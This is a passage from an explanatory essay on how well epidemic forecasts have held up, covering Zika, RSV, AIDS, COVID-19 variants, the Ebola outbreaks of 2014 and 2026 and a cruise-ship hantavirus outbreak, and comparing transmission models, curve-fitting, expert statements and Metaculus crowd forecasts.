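By July 2016 Zika, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe birth defects, had been spreading through Latin America for more than a year. Ferguson's group at Imperial College built a transmission model from the region's Zika data and data on dengue, which the same mosquito carries. According to Wighton, in *Zika epidemic likely to end within three years*, the group expected the epidemic to end within two to three years because too few people would be left to infect. They thought another large epidemic was unlikely for at least ten years, until a new generation had grown up without immunity. The model also implied that mosquito control could prolong the epidemic if it slowed the virus without stopping it, because the population would take longer to build up enough immunity to end it.

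Both predictions have held up well. Reported cases in Brazil fell 88%, from 273,904 in 2016 to 31,754 in 2017, according to *Flavivirus infections and diagnostic challenges for dengue, West Nile and Zika Viruses*. Across South America, reported cases in the first 17 weeks of the year dropped from 80 per 100,000 people in 2016 to 6 in 2017 and less than 1 in 2018. Zika did not disappear, and the Americas had between about 23,000 and 57,000 cases a year after 2016, according to *A Review of the Recent Epidemiology of Zika Virus Infection* (Rabe, Hills and colleagues, 2025). The 2023 total was near the top of that range, but laboratories had confirmed only 11% of those cases, and dengue, which is easy to mistake for Zika, was also widespread that year. The WHO's *Zika epidemiology update* (2026) still describes incidence as much lower than at the peak, and the WHO counted 27,187 suspected cases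 in the Americas in 2025.

The forecast deserves less credit for predicting the turn itself. Reported cases in Brazil had peaked in February, before the group published it, and *Zika epidemic peaking in Latin America* (Rosen, 2016) reports one of the researchers saying at the time of publication that the region was past the peak or very close to it. The harder predictions were that the virus would not surge again the next season and that the lull would last about a decade. A base rate supported the same predictions, since chikungunya, a similar virus, had caused explosive epidemics followed by long quiet periods. Ferguson cited that pattern in support of the model. The mechanism mainly added a reason to expect Zika to follow it.

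Researchers still disagree about whether immunity ended the epidemic. In *Projecting the end of the Zika virus epidemic in Latin America*, O'Reilly, Lowe and colleagues (2018) fitted a model to data from 35 countries and estimated an average R₀ of 1.81, which gives the 45% immunity threshold calculated above. But *Assessing vulnerability for future Zika virus outbreaks using seroprevalence data* cites a threshold of around 65%, based on outbreaks on the Pacific island of Yap and in the Brazilian city of Salvador, and reports that the epidemic seems to have ended in many regions with less immunity than that. In one group of people tested in the Americas, between 53% and 56% had antibodies to Zika, which is above the lower threshold but below the higher one. Dengue and chikungunya also declined in Brazil in 2017, so O'Reilly and colleagues could not rule out the weather, fewer mosquitoes or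 immunity shared between viruses as causes. The prediction could therefore have come true partly for reasons outside the model.

The 2018 projections by O'Reilly and colleagues show that the number of cases is much harder to forecast than whether cases will rise or fall. They correctly concluded that the epidemic was "by and large over", but they projected only 143 reported cases in Brazil for the whole year, with a 95% interval from 29 to 360. Brazil reported 2,234 in the first 17 weeks, including 677 confirmed by laboratories. They projected no cases for Bolivia, which reported 729. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the model covered only large cities and major islands, but the intervals were clearly too narrow to use as forecasts of national totals. The model's timing was also often wrong. In at least 18 of the 35 countries, cases peaked in a month outside the model's plausible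 range, and in Aruba they peaked a year later than the model estimated.

### A respiratory virus returns after lockdown

Respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) infects most children early in life and is a leading cause of infant hospitalizations. In the United States it normally peaks in December or January. School closures, masks and distancing almost eliminated it in 2020, along with several other infections. Forecasters who extended that trend would have predicted very few cases, while those who relied on the frequency of past seasons would have predicted an ordinary winter.

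In *The impact of COVID-19 non-pharmaceutical interventions on the future dynamics* (June 2020), Baker, Park and colleagues instead predicted substantial RSV outbreaks after the restrictions ended, most likely peaking in the winter of 2021–22. They estimated that the restrictions had cut RSV transmission by at least 20%, then ran a version of the SIR model for more than 300 American counties and Mexican states. While the virus was scarce, babies would keep being born and few children would gain immunity, so the susceptible group would grow. In their simulations, longer and stricter controls generally led to larger outbreaks later. They were less sure about influenza because its strains keep changing.

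*Seasonality of Respiratory Syncytial Virus* (Hamid, Winn and colleagues, 2023) reports that no RSV epidemic occurred in the winter of 2020–21. The next one began in May 2021, peaked in July and lasted 33 weeks, compared with a median of 27 before the pandemic. At its peak, 15% of tests were positive, within the pre-pandemic range of 13% to 16%. Another epidemic peaked in November 2022, with 19% of tests positive. Laboratories ran about three times as many tests that season as in 2019–20, so more selective testing is unlikely to explain the higher percentage.

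Baker and colleagues were therefore right that RSV would rebound, but wrong about the timing for the country as a whole. They did better in Florida, where their simulations tended to produce summer outbreaks and the epidemic peaked in June 2021. For Texas they expected only winter peaks, starting in 2022 at the earliest, but the region that includes Texas peaked in July 2021. Their results were scenario projections that assumed a fixed cut in transmission for six months or a year, and they said they could not make precise predictions. But even the one-year scenario, which was close to what happened, gave the wrong season for much of the country.

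Zheng, Pitzer and colleagues (2021) identified a likely reason in *Estimation of the Timing and Intensity of Reemergence of Respiratory Syncytial Virus*. None of their simulations produced a notable summer wave in 2021 unless travellers brought the virus in from elsewhere, because an outbreak needs a source of infection as well as susceptible people. In their model, a larger summer wave also left fewer people to infect the following winter. But this explanation came partly from hindsight, because the team built its first models before the summer wave and then focused on the scenario that matched it best. In that scenario, epidemics returned to their usual timing and size a year later, whereas the actual 2022 epidemic came early and had an unusually high peak.

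A hospital in Lyon used a similar forecast to prepare for its 2021 RSV season. That September, Casalegno, Bents and colleagues fitted the model to eleven years of local RSV tests and predicted a large, early epidemic that would peak in week 48, four weeks sooner than usual (*Application of a forecasting model to mitigate the consequences*, 2023). The epidemic began in week 41, close to the prediction, and the hospital added staff and beds for children. Then admissions unexpectedly peaked in week 44, during the autumn school holiday. The modellers raised their assumed drop in transmission during holidays from 40% to 45% and reran the model. It again showed a higher peak in week 48, so the hospital kept its extra staff. The model overestimated the number of cases, perhaps because children who had missed RSV in 2020 caught it when they were older and less likely to need hospital care.

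The rebound was less regular elsewhere. Influenza A came back quickly in the Chinese city of Hangzhou, while RSV returned late or incompletely, according to *Shifts in acute respiratory pathogen epidemiology*. In South Africa, modellers thought 2022 could bring a heavy RSV season, but hospital admissions stayed near normal. *Modeling the impact of COVID‐19 nonpharmaceutical interventions on respiratory syncytial virus transmission* suggests that masks and caution during the COVID-19 wave at the time may have held the virus back. Immunity also fades at different speeds. *Multiplex serology reveals age-specific immunodynamics of endemic respiratory pathogens* reports that children under five in Seattle lost antibodies to respiratory viruses faster than older people. A model that treats recovery as permanent immunity will miss this, and its error grows with the length of the forecast.

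### Bell curves without a mechanism

An epidemic that uses up its susceptible people produces a hump-shaped curve of cases. A forecaster can fit that curve directly, without modelling the mechanism behind it. William Farr, a British statistician, noticed in 1840 that epidemics tend to rise and fall symmetrically, and later writers turned this into "Farr's law", the claim that cases follow a normal, or bell-shaped, curve.

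In March 1990 Dennis Bregman and Alexander Langmuir of the University of Southern California applied the law to AIDS in the United States. Yearly cases had risen from 920 in 1982 to 19,333 in 1987 (The Globe and Mail, *Experts challenge U.S. report on AIDS forecasting decline*, 1990). On a bell curve, the ratio of each year's cases to the previous year's shrinks by a constant factor. *Lessons from previous predictions of HIV/AIDS in the United States and Japan* (Nishiura, 2007) gives their factor as 0.8647. They projected 21,978 cases for 1988, 1.137 times the 1987 figure. The next ratio was 1.137 × 0.8647 = 0.983, which gives 21,604 cases for 1989. The ratio after that was 0.850, which gives 18,363 for 1990. The same steps give 921 cases in 1995 and a total of about 200,000 for the whole epidemic.

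The United States recorded its 500,000th AIDS case in 1995. The curve had fitted the six years of data closely, but the calculation did not include infections. HIV usually takes many years to cause AIDS. Japanese forecasters of the period used a median delay of about eight and a half years, so half of the people infected in 1987 would fall ill after the middle of 1995. These people already had the virus and, without effective treatment, were almost certain to develop AIDS. According to Nishiura, a blood survey in the late 1980s had implied about five times as many HIV infections as the AIDS cases the bell curve predicted. Critics pointed this out almost immediately, and the journal that published the projection printed two critical editorials alongside it.

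Other researchers used a method called back-calculation, which does account for the delay between infection and illness. It estimates the AIDS cases in a given year by multiplying the infections in each earlier year by the share of people who fall ill after that many years, then adding up the results. The first official American projections made this way were too high, but according to *Chronicle of an Epidemic Foretold*, later ones came down to match the reported cases as estimates of infections and delays improved. One likely reason for the early error is that new infections among gay men had fallen sharply from 1983 to 1985.

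A model with a delay can still fail if its other inputs are poor. The Japanese forecasters assumed that HIV infections would rise in a straight line and that there were 5.1 actual infections for each reported one. They derived this ratio from the share of AIDS patients who already had an HIV diagnosis, which turned out to differ from the share of all infections that doctors had diagnosed. They forecast too many AIDS cases in all three main groups they studied.

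In 2020, *COVID-19 pandemic and Farr's law* applied Farr's law to the new virus. The most influential bell curve that year came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. Its first model, released on 26 March, produced the forecast of 81,000 American deaths that the infectious-disease modellers' survey had improved on. IHME fitted a curve to deaths in places where the epidemic was further along, starting with Wuhan, and assumed that daily deaths would fall in a mirror image of their rise.

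The SIR equations show why this was a bad assumption for an epidemic that a lockdown had interrupted. Infections grow or shrink at a daily rate of γ(R − 1). If R is 2.5 and each infection lasts a week, infections double about every three days. If a lockdown cuts R to 0.9, they take about seven weeks to halve. For infections to fall as fast as they rose, R would have to be −0.5, which is impossible. When the lockdown ends, most people are still susceptible, so infections can grow again.

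IHME's model was more wrong about the course of deaths than about their total. Its 95% interval for total deaths by early August ran from about 38,000 to 162,000, and the count by then was a little over 150,000, barely inside. But the model predicted almost no new deaths by that time, when more than 1,000 Americans were dying each day. Its short-term intervals were also much too narrow. *Learning as We Go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020) compared the early forecasts with deaths in each state on the following day. On the worst day, deaths in more than two-thirds of the states fell outside 95% intervals, which should have missed only one in twenty. Some of these misses reflect irregular reporting of deaths, but a good interval would have allowed for that. IHME added a transmission model in early May.

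### When one strain replaces another

A falling case total can hide a new strain that is growing. Suppose a region has 100 cases a week, 95 from an old strain that is shrinking by 10% a week and 5 from a new strain that is growing by 30% a week.

| Week | Old strain | New strain | Total | New strain's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| 3 | 69 | 11 | 80 | 14% |
| 5 | 56 | 19 | 75 | 25% |
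| 6 | 50 | 24 | 75 | 32% |
| 8 | 41 | 41 | 82 | 50% |
| 10 | 33 | 69 | 102 | 68% |

By week 3 the total has fallen by a fifth. Extending the latest weekly decline of 6% would give a forecast of 52 cases for week 10, about half the true number. A forecaster who tracked the strains separately could have predicted in week 0 that the total would start rising again. The total stops falling when the new strain's gains match the old strain's losses. If the new strain grows by 30% a week and the old one shrinks by 10%, that happens when the new strain makes up 10/(10 + 30), or a quarter, of all cases. The same arithmetic applies to separating China from the rest of the world in February 2020, except that here the two epidemics are in the same place and only laboratory tests can tell them apart.

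The new strain's share of cases is easier to predict than the total, because changes in behaviour can greatly alter the total while barely affecting the share. The ratio of new-strain cases to old-strain cases rises by a factor of 1.3/0.9 = 1.44 each week. If a lockdown cuts both strains' growth factors by a quarter, to 0.975 and 0.675, the ratio still rises by 1.44 a week and the new strain still reaches half of all cases in week 8. But both strains are now shrinking, so the total keeps falling instead of recovering.

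In November 2020, England went through something like the example. Total cases fell during a national lockdown while a new variant, later called Alpha, spread in Kent. Cases then rose steeply in December. British data suggested that Alpha was about 50% more transmissible than earlier strains. In January 2021 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used this figure in a model that started with Alpha at 0.5% of American cases. The model, published in *Emergence of SARS-CoV-2 B.1.1.7 Lineage* (Galloway et al., 2021), predicted that Alpha would be the most common strain in March.

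If the odds that an infection is Alpha rise by half with each generation of infections, Alpha's share takes about 13 generations (ln 199/ln 1.5) to grow from 0.5% to 50%. At five days each, that is 65 days from mid-January, or around 20 March. On 7 April the CDC announced that Alpha had become the most common strain in the United States, so the forecast of its share was accurate to within weeks. The surge was much smaller than feared, with cases rising modestly until mid-April and then falling as vaccination spread.

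Omicron, which scientists in southern Africa identified in November 2021, grew for a different reason. Much of its advantage came from *immune escape*, the ability to infect people who were immune to earlier strains. Suppose an old strain has an R₀ of 6 and 80% of people are immune to it, so its current R is 1.2. A new strain with an R₀ of 5 is less transmissible, but if only 50% of people are immune to it, its R is 2.5 and it takes over quickly. In a population with no immunity, the old strain would spread faster. An advantage measured in one country may therefore not carry over to another with a different history of infection and vaccination. Immune escape also makes forecasts based on the herd immunity threshold less reliable, because it makes recovered people susceptible again.

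Early forecasts still got the direction right. On 2 December 2021 the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control expected Omicron to cause more than half of infections in the European Union and its neighbours "within the next few months", and it did so by January. Estimating the current share was harder because sequencing a sample takes a week or more, so the latest figure is itself a forecast. The CDC first put Omicron at 73% of American cases in the week ending 18 December and a week later revised this to 23%. An error of that size has less effect on forecasts of which variant will become dominant than on forecasts of when. If the odds that a case is Omicron double every three days, its share takes only about ten days to rise from 23% to 73%.

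Abousamra, Figgins and Bedford (2024), in *Fitness models provide accurate short-term forecasts of SARS-CoV-2 variant frequency*, tested such forecasts more systematically, using the data available at each point in 2022. For countries that sequenced many samples, a simple model that gave each strain a constant advantage had a median error of about 0.6 percentage points 30 days ahead and a mean error of about 6 points. The gap suggests that most forecasts were easy, because many strains are either very rare or almost universal, and that errors were much larger when one strain was replacing another. They found that 1,000 sequences a week were enough for accurate short-term forecasts. More sequencing cannot extend the forecast very far, however, because the model includes only strains that laboratories have already found.

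## Ebola: chance, hidden cases and the human response

The equations for immunity and competing strains treat an epidemic as changing smoothly, which is accurate enough once thousands of people have caught the disease. But an outbreak that starts with one patient can end by chance before anyone notices it. Ebola is a severe haemorrhagic fever that people catch from the body fluids of someone who is ill or has died of it. Animals have passed it to people dozens of times, and before 2026 only two of the resulting outbreaks had exceeded 1,000 cases. Both ended because people isolated the sick, traced their contacts and changed how they buried the dead, not because the virus ran out of people to infect. Forecasting the size of an Ebola outbreak therefore largely means forecasting what people will do.

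### Why most introductions die out

Epidemiologists model the first stage of an outbreak as a *branching process*, in which the first case infects a random number of people, each of them infects a random number of others, and so on. The number of people each case infects has an average of R and a variance of R + R²/k, where k is the measure of unevenness that Riou and Althaus estimated for Wuhan.

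Let pₙ be the probability that a case infects exactly n people, and q the probability that a chain starting from one case dies out. If the case infects n people, all n of their chains must die out too, which happens with probability qⁿ. Averaging over every possible n gives

q = p₀ + p₁q + p₂q² + p₃q³ + …

If R is 1 or less, the only solution is q = 1, so every chain eventually ends. If R is above 1, there is a second, smaller solution, which is the probability of extinction. Epidemiologists usually assume that the number of people each case infects follows a negative binomial distribution. The sum on the right then equals (1 + R(1 − q)/k)^(−k), the expression used earlier for Wuhan.

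The table shows the results for a virus with an R of 1.5. In the first column it spreads fairly evenly, and in the second a few cases cause most infections.

| R = 1.5 | k = 1 | k = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases that infect nobody | 40% | 65% |
| Chance that one introduction dies out | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Chance that at least one of five introductions causes an epidemic | 87% | 48% |
| Simultaneous cases at which the chance of dying out by luck falls below 5% | 8 | 24 |

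The third row comes from 1 − q⁵, which assumes that the five introductions are independent. The two viruses have the same R, so an epidemic of either would grow by half in each generation, but one virus is nearly twice as likely as the other to start an epidemic.

These figures limit what a forecaster can learn from a history of small outbreaks. With k at 0.2, about seven in eight introductions fade out even though R is well above 1, so we would expect even a virus that can cause a large epidemic to have a long record of outbreaks that ended after a few dozen cases. That record gives a fair estimate of what will happen after the next animal infects a person. It is a poor guide once responders have found hundreds of patients, because by then luck can no longer end the outbreak and its course depends on whether people can push R below 1.

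### The projection of 1.4 million cases

In September 2014, with Ebola spreading through Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, the CDC projected that Liberia and Sierra Leone would report about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015 if trends continued without further intervention or changes in how communities behaved. Cases were doubling every 15 to 20 days in Liberia and every 30 to 40 days in Sierra Leone. The modellers also compared the number of hospital beds their model implied with the number in use in late August, and concluded that there were about 2.5 real cases for every reported one. Correcting for this raised the projection to 1.4 million.

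The projection's arithmetic was correct. Liberia had reported about 1,400 cases by late August. Doubling every 17 days, that count would grow about 370-fold in the 145 days to 20 January, to more than 500,000. But the whole epidemic, including Guinea, ended in 2016 with about 28,600 reported cases. Multiplying that total by 2.5 gives about 72,000, a twentieth of the projection.

Much of the gap arose because the projection assumed no further intervention and no change in community behaviour, and both happened. Governments and aid agencies intervened on a very large scale. Liberian communities began keeping away from the sick and accepting safer burials, and cases there were falling by late October, before most of the new foreign-built treatment units had opened. The CDC had stated its assumption, though it was unlikely to hold because frightened people rarely wait for an official intervention.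 The CDC had also published a second scenario, in which about 70% of patients would be in treatment units or in safer arrangements at home by late December and the epidemic would be nearly over by 20 January. New cases had fallen steeply by that date, so the second scenario was much closer to what happened. The headline figure of 1.4 million was a scenario projection, and anyone who quoted it as a forecast, as Zeynep Tufekci's warning that year came close to doing, left out the assumption behind it.

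The rest of the gap was model error. The model assumed that every patient could meet new susceptible people indefinitely, so cases kept growing at a constant rate. But Ebola spreads mostly among relatives, carers and mourners, and a family soon has nobody left to infect. The modellers also took a correction for hidden cases from a single date and applied it to the following five months.

It is hard to say how much of the gap each cause explains, because nobody could observe what would have happened if neither the response nor people's behaviour had changed. A shorter forecast gives some indication, because assuming constant growth led to a much smaller error over six weeks than over five months. The WHO's response team, also assuming no change in control measures, projected more than 20,000 cases by 2 November 2014, about six weeks ahead. About 13,000 were reported, so the projection was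 too high by a factor of 1.5. The CDC's uncorrected figure, for a date almost five months after its last data, was too high by a factor of nearly 30, since Liberia and Sierra Leone had reported about 19,000 cases by 20 January.

### Bundibugyo virus in 2026

Bundibugyo virus is one of several species that cause Ebola disease, and it has no approved vaccine or drug. Its earlier outbreaks were small, with 149 cases in Uganda in 2007 and 56 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) in 2012, according to Impakter. On 15 May 2026 the two countries declared new outbreaks, centred on Ituri province in the north-eastern DRC. By 2 June laboratories had confirmed 378 cases, nearly twice as many as in both earlier outbreaks combined.

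Three days later the CDC published projections to 22 August in *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* (Mooring, Koval and colleagues, 2026). The team used a branching process, starting each simulation with one person who had caught the virus from an animal. They kept only simulations in which the first death came by 24 April and deaths reached a set number by 24 May, and they continued until they had 500 of these. In the main analysis the required number was 50, which put the first infection around 19 February.

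From 24 May the simulated responders isolated a fixed share of patients, on average two days after symptoms began. Once isolated, patients infected nobody. The median R before isolation was 2.51, so isolating a share s of patients cuts R to roughly 2.51 × (1 − s), or slightly more because patients can infect others before they are isolated.

| Share of patients isolated | Approximate R | Simulations with at least 20,000 cases by 22 August |
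|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 | 65% |
| 50% | 1.3 | 17% |
| 70% | 0.8 | 1% |
| 95% | 0.1 | 0% |

With 20% of patients isolated, 85% of the simulations passed 10,000 cases and 69% reached 4,000 deaths. With 70% isolated, about one in 20 passed 10,000 cases and one in ten reached 2,000 deaths. Isolation makes this much difference because an outbreak shrinks only if R, the average number of people each patient infects, falls below 1, which requires isolating more than 60% of patients (1 − 1/2.51). If each generation of infections takes two weeks, there are about 6.4 generations in 90 days. Over that time, new infections per generation would grow almost 90-fold at an R of 2.0 and about fivefold at 1.3.

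Nobody knew how many people had died by 24 May. The DRC had reported 10 confirmed deaths and 223 suspected ones, so Mooring and colleagues repeated the analysis with 100 and 200 deaths. At 200 deaths, even 70% isolation left a 42% chance of at least 10,000 cases. Assuming more deaths has about the same effect as assuming a later response, because the outbreak is larger when isolation begins. They attributed the danger mainly to the outbreak's late discovery and found no evidence that the virus was spreading unusually fast.

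The estimate of R was less certain than the estimate of the starting size. The team took R from published estimates for earlier Ebola outbreaks, and fitting the model to a single death count barely changed it. The R values in the simulations they kept were nearly identical to the ones they had put in, because a fast outbreak that began late can produce the same count as a slow one that began early. Yet R had a large effect on the outcome. In the scenario with 50 deaths and 70% isolation, 20% of the simulations with an above-median R reached 2,000 deaths, and none of those with a below-median R did.

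The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) criticised this choice twelve days later. Its *Overview of available modelling evidence to inform the scale and potential spread* (2026) cites an analysis of the 2012 Bundibugyo outbreak that estimated R at 1.37 (interval 0.85 to 2.02), and warns that the CDC may have overestimated the number of infections. With an R of 1.37 and 20% isolation, new infections per generation would less than double in 90 days. But the 2012 estimate may be too low for 2026, since an outbreak that ended after 56 cases is likely to have had an unusually low R or an effective response. The Epiforecasts group estimated R from the 2026 data and got an interval from 1.29 to 3.06. Responders could easily stop an outbreak at the low end of that range but would struggle to slow one at the high end.

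ECDC also noted that the CDC's model left out people's own precautions, as the 2014 model had. In each simulation, isolation stayed at the same level for all 90 days, so the outbreak again grew or shrank at a nearly constant rate.

### How many cases were hidden

The simulations counted all cases, whether or not a laboratory had confirmed them. To compare them with official figures, we need to know how many cases those figures left out. Epiforecasts used suspected and confirmed cases, deaths, and cases exported to Uganda to estimate that between 2,321 and 8,011 people had caught the virus by 13 June. Laboratories had confirmed 782 cases by then, so the estimate is 3.0 to 10.2 times the confirmed count.

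Two earlier estimates, both for mid-May, were much lower. Imperial College London put infections at 1.2 to 2.4 times the reported count, and the American group Epistorm put them at 0.4 to 2.7 times. These ratios are probably not comparable with Epiforecasts' later one. In mid-May, laboratories had confirmed only a handful of cases, and almost all the reported cases were only suspected, some of which later tested negative. By June, Epiforecasts could divide by confirmed cases, a smaller and more reliable count. Inferring an outbreak's size from exported cases, the method that had revealed Wuhan's hidden epidemic, was useful again here. Scientific American described an estimate for 27 May that was based on three cases found in Uganda and was fairly consistent with a second model's result.

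The CDC's scenarios are hard to score because it is uncertain how many cases went undetected. By 22 August the DRC had recorded 5,514 confirmed cases and 2,642 deaths, according to *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026) from ESCMID, a European society of infectious-disease specialists. If June's ratio of actual to confirmed cases still held, between about 16,500 and 56,000 people had caught the virus. The ratio had probably fallen as laboratories expanded, but the true total would pass 10,000 at a ratio of only about 1.8, and 20,000 at about 3.6. Many new patients had no known link to earlier ones, which suggests that plenty of cases were still being missed.

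Deaths allow a firmer test. Confirmed deaths alone exceeded 2,000. Only 10% of simulations reached that number in the scenario with 50 starting deaths and 70% isolation, and 27% did with 100 starting deaths. So responders probably isolated far fewer than 70% of patients, or the outbreak was already larger in May than the main analysis assumed. In a 5 June press briefing, CDC's *Update on Ebola Outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026), Satish Pillai, who led the agency's response, said he could not give a percentage for isolation but believed it was at the lower end of the scenarios.

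If isolation was near 20%, the matching scenario gave a 69% chance of at least 4,000 deaths. The confirmed toll was about a third below 4,000, and unrecorded deaths could account for the difference. The projection was therefore either about right or somewhat too high, and much closer than the one in 2014.

### From doubling to a steady count

The confirmed count kept rising after August, but the curve changed shape. The table combines WHO counts with ECDC's figure for 13 June. The last two columns cover the period since the previous row.

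| Date in 2026 | Confirmed cases | New cases a day | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June | 515 | | |
| 13 June | 782 | 38 | 12 days |
| 30 July | 3,605 | 60 | 21 days |
| 12 August | 4,665 | 82 | 35 days |
| 26 August | 5,794 | 81 | 45 days |
| 6 October | 8,728 | 72 | 69 days |
| 2 December | 12,550 | 67 | 109 days |

Since August the outbreak has added between 67 and 82 confirmed cases a day. Steady daily cases imply an R close to 1. Immunity can't explain this, because only a tiny fraction of the people in the affected provinces have had the disease. The response and the public's caution may strengthen when cases rise and weaken when they fall, which would hold R near 1. Alternatively, laboratories and contact tracers may have reached a limit on how many cases they can find, in which case the true epidemic could still be growing.

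Official reports contain some evidence for the second explanation. According to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), tracers reached 79% to 84% of patients' known contacts each week in October and November, against a target of 95%. Armed violence, poor transport and people fleeing their homes hindered the tracing. The share of confirmed patients who died also rose, from 44% in WHO figures for 30 July to 49.5% on 2 December. That could mean responders were missing milder cases, though the share also tends to rise when growth slows, because deaths lag behind diagnoses.

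Uganda's outbreak of the same virus ended at 20 cases. Uganda had confirmed 15 by 2 June, and Pillai said that all of those in Kampala, the capital, were linked to travel from the DRC. The WHO and Africa's disease-control agency declared the outbreak over on 27 August. ESCMID also mentions an imported case in France. With an R of 1.5 and a k of 0.2, most single introductions would have died out anyway, so luck may have helped. But Uganda also knew what it was looking for and, unlike the DRC, could trace nearly every case to its source.

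### What experts and crowds expected

Reporters asked several specialists about the CDC's projections on the day they were released. Jeremy Konyndyk, who had worked on the American response in 2014, had told NPR that this outbreak had "more momentum at time of detection" than the West African one (*CDC report*, 2026). He was right about that. The WHO's first notice of the West African outbreak, in March 2014, listed 49 cases. Justin Lessler, an epidemiologist at the University of North Carolina, thought the outlook need not be so pessimistic, because local efforts could make a difference, but he called outbreaks of the projected size "completely possible". Jennifer Nuzzo, who directs a pandemic research centre at Brown University, saw a "dangerous trajectory" but told reporters not to read too much into the specific numbers, as the Florida television station WFTV reported.

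All three statements have held up, partly because they were cautious. None included a probability or a number of cases, so we can't score them, unlike the forecasts that researchers collected from Ebola experts in 2019–20 and compared with models. A reader deciding whether to plan for 2,000 cases or 20,000 would have learned only that both were possible.

Forecasters on Metaculus did give numbers, but they were too low. In *How many deaths will be attributed to the 2026 Ebola Bundibugyo outbreak* (2026), the crowd forecast 187 deaths reported by 31 May, and the result was 301. There were 34 forecasters, but many were probably not people, because the question belonged to MiniBench, a series Metaculus set up to test AI forecasting programs. The death count was also uncertain. Laboratories had confirmed only 63 deaths by 2 June, so most of the 301 must have been suspected deaths, and the WHO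 sharply cut the count of suspected cases that week.

A longer-range question is more informative, though only nine forecasters had answered it. In early June they expected 1,442 confirmed cases by 1 September and 3,680 by the end of the outbreak. The count passed 1,442 in early July and 3,680 around the start of August. WHO had counted 5,794 by 26 August, four times the September forecast, and the December count is more than three times the forecast for the whole outbreak.

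The forecast for September required the outbreak to slow almost immediately. Going from 515 cases on 6 June to 1,442 on 1 September means an average of 11 new cases a day, but laboratories were already confirming about 38 a day by the second week of June. Even a forecaster who expected a strong response should have allowed for people who had already caught the virus and would fall ill over the following weeks. If responders had cut R to 0.75 overnight, each current case would still have led to an average of four cases in total, counting itself, by the formula 1/(1 − R).

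### Which method came closest

Straight-line projections came closest to the confirmed count. If cases had kept rising by 38 a day from 13 June, there would have been about 3,450 on 22 August, 37% below the actual 5,514. If they had kept doubling every 12 days, there would have been about 51,000, more than nine times the actual count. A straight line from 12 August, based on the previous two weeks' increase, gives about 13,800 cases on 2 December, 10% too high, whereas doubling every 35 days gives 43,000.

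The result was the reverse for COVID-19 in February and March 2020, when the straight line failed and doubling was closer. Most countries did little about COVID-19 in those weeks, while responders in Ituri were already isolating patients and people there had good reason to fear a disease that was killing almost half of those diagnosed, so a forecaster could have expected Ebola's growth to slow. It was much harder to know that new cases would level off instead of falling as they had in West Africa. The straight line succeeded partly by luck, and it would have given no warning if the response had collapsed.

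The CDC's model gave no single forecast to compare with these. Jason Asher, the director of its forecasting centre, told the briefing that "a scenario is not a forecast". The model was more useful than the straight line for judging how bad the outbreak could become and what would prevent that. Mooring and colleagues warned that with little isolation the outbreak could become the second-largest Ebola outbreak in history within three months, and it did so in less than two. The previous second-largest, in the eastern DRC in 2018–20, had 3,317 confirmed cases according to WHO (2026), and the new outbreak had passed that total by 30 July. The nine Metaculus forecasters' figure for September was less than half that total.

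The crowd's numbers look as if they were based on how often Ebola outbreaks stay small. This was the DRC's seventeenth outbreak, and only one of the previous sixteen had passed 1,000 cases. The forecast of 3,680 cases for the whole outbreak is also close to the size of that one exception. We can't be sure, because the published numbers come without explanations. If they were based on that frequency, the forecasters' mistake was their choice of reference class. A better one was earlier Ebola outbreaks that had exceeded 378 cases, the number laboratories had confirmed in this outbreak by 2 June 2026. There were only three. One, in northern Uganda in 2000–01, ended at 425, and the other two went on to more than 3,000. Three cases are too few for a reliable frequency, but they would have given forecasters a reason to doubt a median of 1,442.

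It is harder to find anyone whom the memory of 2014 misled. None of the specialists whom reporters quoted argued that the CDC's new figure of 20,000 cases should be divided by 20 because the agency had overshot by that factor in 2014. That would have given about 1,000 cases, which the count passed in June. Konyndyk used 2014 correctly, to compare how far each outbreak had spread before anyone found it. The CDC had also learned from 2014, when its headline was the scenario in which nothing changed. In 2026 it published scenarios for four levels of isolation, and its summary led with the effect of isolating 70% of patients. The model had changed less, since it still did not account for people responding to the outbreak.

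### The hantavirus on the *Hondius*

In the spring of 2026, passengers on the cruise ship *Hondius* fell ill with a hantavirus, a rare and often deadly infection that people usually catch from rodents. Health authorities in several countries began monitoring the passengers and their contacts. In Metaculus' *Respiratory Outlook 2025/26* (2026), dated 15 May, forecasters gave a 2% chance that the WHO would declare the virus an international emergency that year. They gave a 15% chance that at least five people who had not been on the ship would turn out to have caught it in the outbreak.

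The forecasters reasoned from the mechanism of transmission. Patients usually pass the virus on only after they develop acute symptoms, which keeps transmission low and makes quarantine easier than for most diseases. They also noted two weaknesses in this argument. The incubation period runs from one to eight weeks, which makes it hard to trace contacts and keep them isolated, and one passenger had travelled while already ill.

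Low transmission is only part of the reason to expect containment. Andes virus, the one hantavirus known to spread between people, infected 34 people in and around the Argentine village of Epuyén in 2018–19. Investigators estimated that R was about 2.1 before officials isolated patients and quarantined their contacts, and just under 1 afterwards. Without these measures, such a virus can sustain an epidemic, at least for a while. It is controllable because infected people are visibly ill when they become infectious, so isolating them can prevent most of the infections they would otherwise cause.

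Ebola patients also do not infect others before their symptoms begin, and the CDC's simulations assumed this. That property made the *Hondius* outbreak look manageable, but it did not contain the outbreak in Ituri, where the response started from a worse position. The ship had a passenger list, and the authorities knew whom to monitor while there were still only a few cases. In Ituri, a region at war, the virus had probably spread for about three months before the outbreak was declared, and responders never had a complete list of contacts. A forecaster who knew only how each virus spreads would have judged the two outbreaks about equally containable.

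No confirmed secondary infections had been linked to the ship's outbreak when Metaculus published its forecasts. That was encouraging but weak evidence, because incubation can take up to eight weeks and a person exposed in mid-May could still have fallen ill in July.

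## Scored contests between models, experts and crowds

Since the 2013–14 flu season, researchers have run contests that give several methods the same questions week after week and score every answer. These contests are a fairer test than comparing selected outbreaks, which can make almost any method look good. Models of transmission have rarely come out clearly ahead, which is the strongest evidence against a general rule that mechanisms beat judgment. But most of the contests covered familiar diseases or epidemics that were already well established, and many of the transmission models used little information beyond the latest trend.

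### How the contests work

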